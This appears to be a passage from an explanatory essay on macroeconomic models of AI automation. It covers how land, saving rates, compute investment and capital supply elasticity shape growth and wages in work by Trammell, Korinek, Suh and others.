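Before automation, capital earns about 33 percent of output, and technology growth of 1 percent a year makes output grow 1.5 percent a year. After full automation, with land earning 5 percent of output, capital earns 95 percent and output grows 20 percent a year. Each improvement in technology raises output, the extra output pays for more capital, and that capital raises output again by almost as much. Growth is no longer explosive, but it is more than ten times as fast as before automation. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2001 model inspired this one, estimated that growth would jump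 from 4.3 to 45 percent a year if the cost of effective capital halved every two years.

The saving rate does not appear in the formula, so in the long run it affects only the level of output. But with a land share of 5 percent, it also affects growth for a very long time. Suppose that, when automation is complete, a year's output is half the value of the capital stock, and 10 percent of capital wears out each year. If people save 20 percent of output, they can only replace the capital that wears out, and output at first grows by 1 percent a year. Growth takes about fifty years to reach 6 percent and a century to reach 11 percent. If they save 53 percent, the rate a long-lived saver with η = 2 and ρ = 0.04 eventually chooses, growth starts at about 17 percent. People alive at the time can therefore realistically expect the revision's 20 percent growth only if saving rises well above today's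 level.

Land would be even less of an obstacle if machines also did research. Trammell and Korinek's condition for output to approach infinity at a finite date allows for a fixed factor such as land. If land's share is 5 percent and ideas become harder to find at the rate estimated in the last section, capital would need to do only about 15 percent of research to meet this condition.

### If nothing can replace the scarce input

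All of this assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between capital and land. If the elasticity is below one, land limits output just as labor does today. Korinek and Stiglitz analyzed this case in 2019. As machines accumulate, landowners receive nearly all of the income, and output approaches a ceiling that better machines cannot raise.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and land earns 5 percent of output today. Output can then grow at most twentyfold, and people who choose how much to save would stop adding to capital before output reached that limit. With A = 0.5 and the same ρ and δ, they would stop when the return on capital fell to 14 percent. By then, output would have grown about ninefold and land would earn 47 percent of it. Growth beyond the twentyfold limit would require technology that produces more from each unit of land or minerals.

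Trammell and Korinek think a limit from natural resources is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics are common in low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep mining and refining them.

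The small income share is weaker evidence than it looks. Trammell and Korinek note that it may have stayed low only because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently, and that this progress would have to speed up along with the rest of the economy. Fast growth would also reach distant limits sooner. If energy use grew in line with output, a five-thousandfold increase would take about 430 years at 2 percent a year but only 47 years at 20 percent.

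## Can capital accumulate as fast as work is automated?

Most of the saving results so far describe an economy in which machines can already do all the work. Before that point, saving also affects wages. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it move into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower wages. More capital makes their labor scarce again and raises wages. Korinek and Suh built their model to study this race between automation and capital accumulation.

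### When labor stops being scarce

Production in the model consists of many small tasks, such as recalling an economic theory or reading the expression on a student's face. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially over time, and in these tasks one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Only people can do the remaining tasks. Tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5.

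In the model, the set of tasks is fixed, so a new occupation such as prompt engineering counts as a new combination of old tasks. Trammell and Korinek agree that machines able to match every human capability could also do any new task. But they warn that counting only today's tasks may understate how far off full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

Firms spread capital over the tasks that machines can do and labor over the rest. At the start of the simulations, 4.6 units of capital cover 61 percent of tasks, and one unit of labor covers the other 39 percent. A task done by machines therefore gets about three times as much input as a task done by people. Labor is the scarce input, and a unit of labor earns about nine times as much as a unit of capital.

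If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, labor stays scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

The left side is 4.6 at the start and the right side is 1.55. If capital stayed at 4.6, the two sides would be equal once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, the remaining tasks cannot employ all the workers, so some of them do the same tasks as machines. Capital and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin, and nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to use the unit of capital that could replace her. Her wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50, which is the productivity of capital, A. The threshold does not depend on σ, so strong complementarity between tasks does not prevent the economy from crossing it.

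The table applies the model's formulas to different degrees of automation. The last column gives the capital stock that would keep the wage at 1.40.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital stays at 4.6 | Capital needed to keep the wage at 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 8.1 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 16 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 33 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 167 |

With a fixed capital stock, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. Early on, the productivity gained by shifting plentiful capital into new tasks outweighs the effect of crowding workers into fewer tasks. Trammell and Korinek call this initial rise in wages robust, but in this calibration it already depends on new capital. If the stock stayed at 4.6, wages would peak when machines could do 58 percent of tasks, but the simulations start at 61 percent.

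### The saving rate that keeps wages from falling

Korinek and Suh derive the saving rate at which capital accumulation exactly offsets the effect of automation on wages. They leave out depreciation, so the rate is net. When σ is 0.5, their formula becomes

s = [Φ/(1 − Φ) + 2 − k/ℓ] × (K/Y) × (growth rate of Φ),

where k is capital per automated task and ℓ is labor per remaining task. The first two terms in the brackets reflect the crowding of workers into fewer tasks. The third reflects the gain from putting plentiful capital to wider use, which is why a larger k/ℓ lowers the required saving.

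Trammell and Korinek do not put numbers into this formula, but with their starting values the term in brackets is 1.55 + 2 − 2.97, or about 0.58, and K/Y is 2.15. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people have to save about 0.8 percent of output to keep wages from falling. Automation at an even pace requires them to save 4 percent if it finishes in 20 years and 16 percent if it finishes in five. Replacing worn-out capital takes another 21.5 percent of output in each case.

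These rates hold only at the start. Late in the process, the capital needed to maintain the wage doubles each time the number of tasks left to automate halves. On the 20-year path, the share of tasks automated rises from 95 to 99 percent in about two years, and capital would have to grow fivefold in that time. That is impossible even if people consumed nothing, since capital could then grow by only about 40 percent a year.

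### How fast can automation go if some tasks always remain?

Full automation might never happen, because some tasks may be too complex for machines or society may reserve some for people, such as the work of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 covers the case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The ratio of automated to remaining tasks, Φ/(1 − Φ), then eventually grows at that rate, and labor stays scarce only if capital grows at least as fast.

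Capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, which is also the growth rate after full automation with their parameters. The table shows what this limit implies for different rates of automation.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
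| More than 18% | Wages fall to 0.50 and stay there | 18% |

Below 9 percent, capital is plentiful and the shortage of tasks it can do limits growth, so faster automation raises wages. Above 9 percent, the shortage of capital limits growth. Faster automation then lowers wage growth because each remaining task gets more workers without enough new capital to go with them.

In the March 2024 version of the paper, the proposition wrongly gives the limit of the labor share as one when the automation rate is between 9 and 18 percent. The growth rates in the same proposition imply that the labor share tends to zero. At an automation rate of 12 percent, for example, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18 percent. In the appendix proof, capital's share of income also tends to one.

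The 18 percent limit depends on people saving 56 percent of output. At the starting saving rate of 21.5 percent, capital would grow by less than 1 percent a year. Automating even 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year would then eventually make wages collapse, although that would take centuries.

Fixing the saving rate at 56 percent also overstates the labor share when automation is slow. At an automation rate of 1 percent, the paper's formula gives a long-run labor share of 57 percent. But by the Euler equation, a long-lived saver in an economy growing by 2 percent a year would save 40 percent of output, and the labor share would settle at 40 percent.

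A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would limit automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Korinek and Suh simulate this policy in an economy that would otherwise reach full automation in 20 years. The limit starts to slow automation in year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing, but output eventually falls almost 100 percent short of what full automation would have allowed. A fixed factor such as land would undermine the policy, since capital would stop accumulating and automation at any constant rate would overtake it.

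### Four simulated transitions

In the simulations, households choose how much to save. The scenarios differ only in how task complexity is distributed. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages grow almost as fast.

In one scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years, and in another, after five. These timelines come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that artificial general intelligence might be five to 20 years away. On the 20-year path, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. On the five-year path, they collapse after about three years.

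The fourth scenario combines a burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that machines cannot yet do. Wages collapse early, as on the five-year path, but people keep accumulating capital. By about year nine, there is enough capital to make labor scarce again, and wages resume growing. So a collapse in wages would not show that machines were about to take over all work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which retells the four scenarios for a wider audience, concludes that policy must be able to adapt as the path becomes clearer.

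Wages can recover only if there are still tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh prove that if machines can do every task, they are perfect substitutes for workers, so the wage equals A no matter how much people save.

If machines could do 99 percent of tasks and people had unlimited time to accumulate capital, the same parameters imply that wages would reach about 800 times their starting level. They would then drop to 0.50 when machines took over the last 1 percent. In the model, every household also owns capital, so it keeps getting richer even after its wage collapses. Wages would also rise if A rose, for example because machines had sped up research.

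### How low would the wage be?

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek object that we cannot infer the wage after full automation from today's data, even if the model is otherwise right. A calibration fits the production function introduced earlier, Y = [(AK)^r + (BL)^r]^(1/r), to data on output, capital and wages. The function Y = [(AK)^r + a₁(a₂BL)^r]^(1/r) fits the same data equally well if a₁ × a₂^r = 1 at today's value of r. Once machines are perfect substitutes for workers, r becomes one, and the wage is B under the first function but a₁a₂B under the second.

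The difference can be large. If σ is 0.5 today, r is −1. Setting both a₁ and a₂ to 2 then leaves today's economy unchanged but makes the wage after full automation four times as high, while setting both to one half makes it a quarter as high. The fall from 1.40 to 0.50 depends on the assumption that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive in every automated task, and no one has measured whether they are. The result that further saving stops raising wages holds under either function.

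### When capital is built for particular tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that firms can move existing capital into a newly automated task at once, but a bakery cannot use its ovens to run a language model. In an extension, Korinek and Suh assume that each unit of capital works only in the task it was built for, and that construction can start only after the task becomes automatable. Their main example is compute, the chips and data centers that AI runs on.

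If many tasks become automatable at once, there is at first no compute to do them, so people keep doing them. Compute then earns as much as the workers it replaces, and all investment goes into it. As compute accumulates, it pushes people into the tasks that can't be automated, and wages fall. Once it has replaced everyone in the newly automated tasks, additional compute complements workers, and wages rise again. The return on compute then drops quickly until it matches the return on other capital.

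Suppose that machines suddenly become able to do another 10 percent of all tasks, while other capital stays constant. Under the model's formulas and starting values, compute initially returns 140 percent a year, against 16 percent for other capital. Replacing all the people in these tasks takes compute worth 16 percent of a year's output, and by then wages have fallen by a fifth. When compute reaches 35 percent of a year's output, both kinds of capital earn 27 percent and wages are 5 percent below their starting level. Further investment in both kinds of capital raises wages.

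In the main model, more saving supports wages as long as labor is scarce. Here, the first round of saving lowers wages because it pays for the compute that the new technology needs to replace workers. A shortage of compute therefore delays both the fall in wages and their recovery.

### Replacing saving decisions with a supply curve

The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues published in September 2026 also divide production into tasks that are gross complements, but they run only to 2030 and do not model saving decisions. Instead, the capital stock rises by ε percent for each 1 percent increase that AI causes in the rental rate of capital (its yearly return before depreciation). AI leads to no extra capital by 2030 if ε is zero, while firms can get any amount of capital at the usual return if ε is infinite.

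Korinek and colleagues take the form of this curve from a 2022 model by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth in the long run when returns are higher. That model implies an ε of about 6. They use 3 because much of the evidence points to a less responsive supply and households would need decades to adjust fully. They acknowledge that 3 is still higher than the value implied by five years of saving at historical rates. They still chose it because automating cognitive work mostly requires compute, which firms can finance in a world market and build in a year or two.

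The choice strongly affects wages. The next table applies their equations to the middle scenario, "substantial change", in which AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work in 2030. All figures are changes relative to an economy without AI, and they leave out unemployment and AI's small effect on research.

| ε | Capital stock | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +2% | −10% |
| 1 | +10% | +7% | −2% |
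| 3 | +14% | +9% | +2% |
| 6 | +16% | +10% | +3% |
| Infinite | +19% | +11% | +5% |

When AI takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to capital, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Firms then want much more capital. If little is available, its rental rate rises, and each 1 percent rise in that rate lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent. By the paper's approximate formula, average wages fall if ε is below about 0.8 in the modest scenario, 1.3 in the substantial one and 1.0 in the extreme one. The threshold is highest in the substantial scenario because AI displaces a lot of work there but lowers costs less than in the extreme scenario.

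With ε at 3, average wages rise in all three scenarios. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI, but the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, so total labor income is only 0.5 percent higher. The return on capital after depreciation rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent.

The supply curve does not ensure that people save enough to provide this capital. Without AI, the capital stock in the model is worth about three and a half years of GDP. In the extreme scenario it is 56 percent larger in 2030, and nearly all of the increase comes after mid-2026. People would therefore have to invest roughly half of GDP a year on top of ordinary investment. The substantial scenario requires about 14 percent of GDP a year. The model allows foreigners to finance part of this and does not track how much Americans consume, so it cannot show whether Americans would be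 willing to save the rest. The growth figures for the extreme scenario therefore depend on an investment boom that the paper does not explain.

### How much is the economy investing now?

The share of output going into AI hardware is still small by these standards. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on all information processing equipment at $0.5 trillion in 2024, or less than 2 percent of GDP. This includes a lot of equipment unrelated to AI, and part of the spending only replaces old machines.

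The stock of computing power has nevertheless grown much faster than capital does in any of the models above. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

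Keeping up this pace would soon require much more saving. In five years, capacity would double six times. If hardware prices halved every 2.5 years, the rate that Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, they would halve twice, so spending would have to double four times, to sixteen times its initial level. If AI hardware made up a quarter of the 2024 spending on information processing equipment, a sixteenfold increase would bring it to about 7 percent of that year's GDP. A single country could borrow much of this in the world capital market that Korinek and colleagues rely on, but the world as a whole would have to consume less or invest less in other things.
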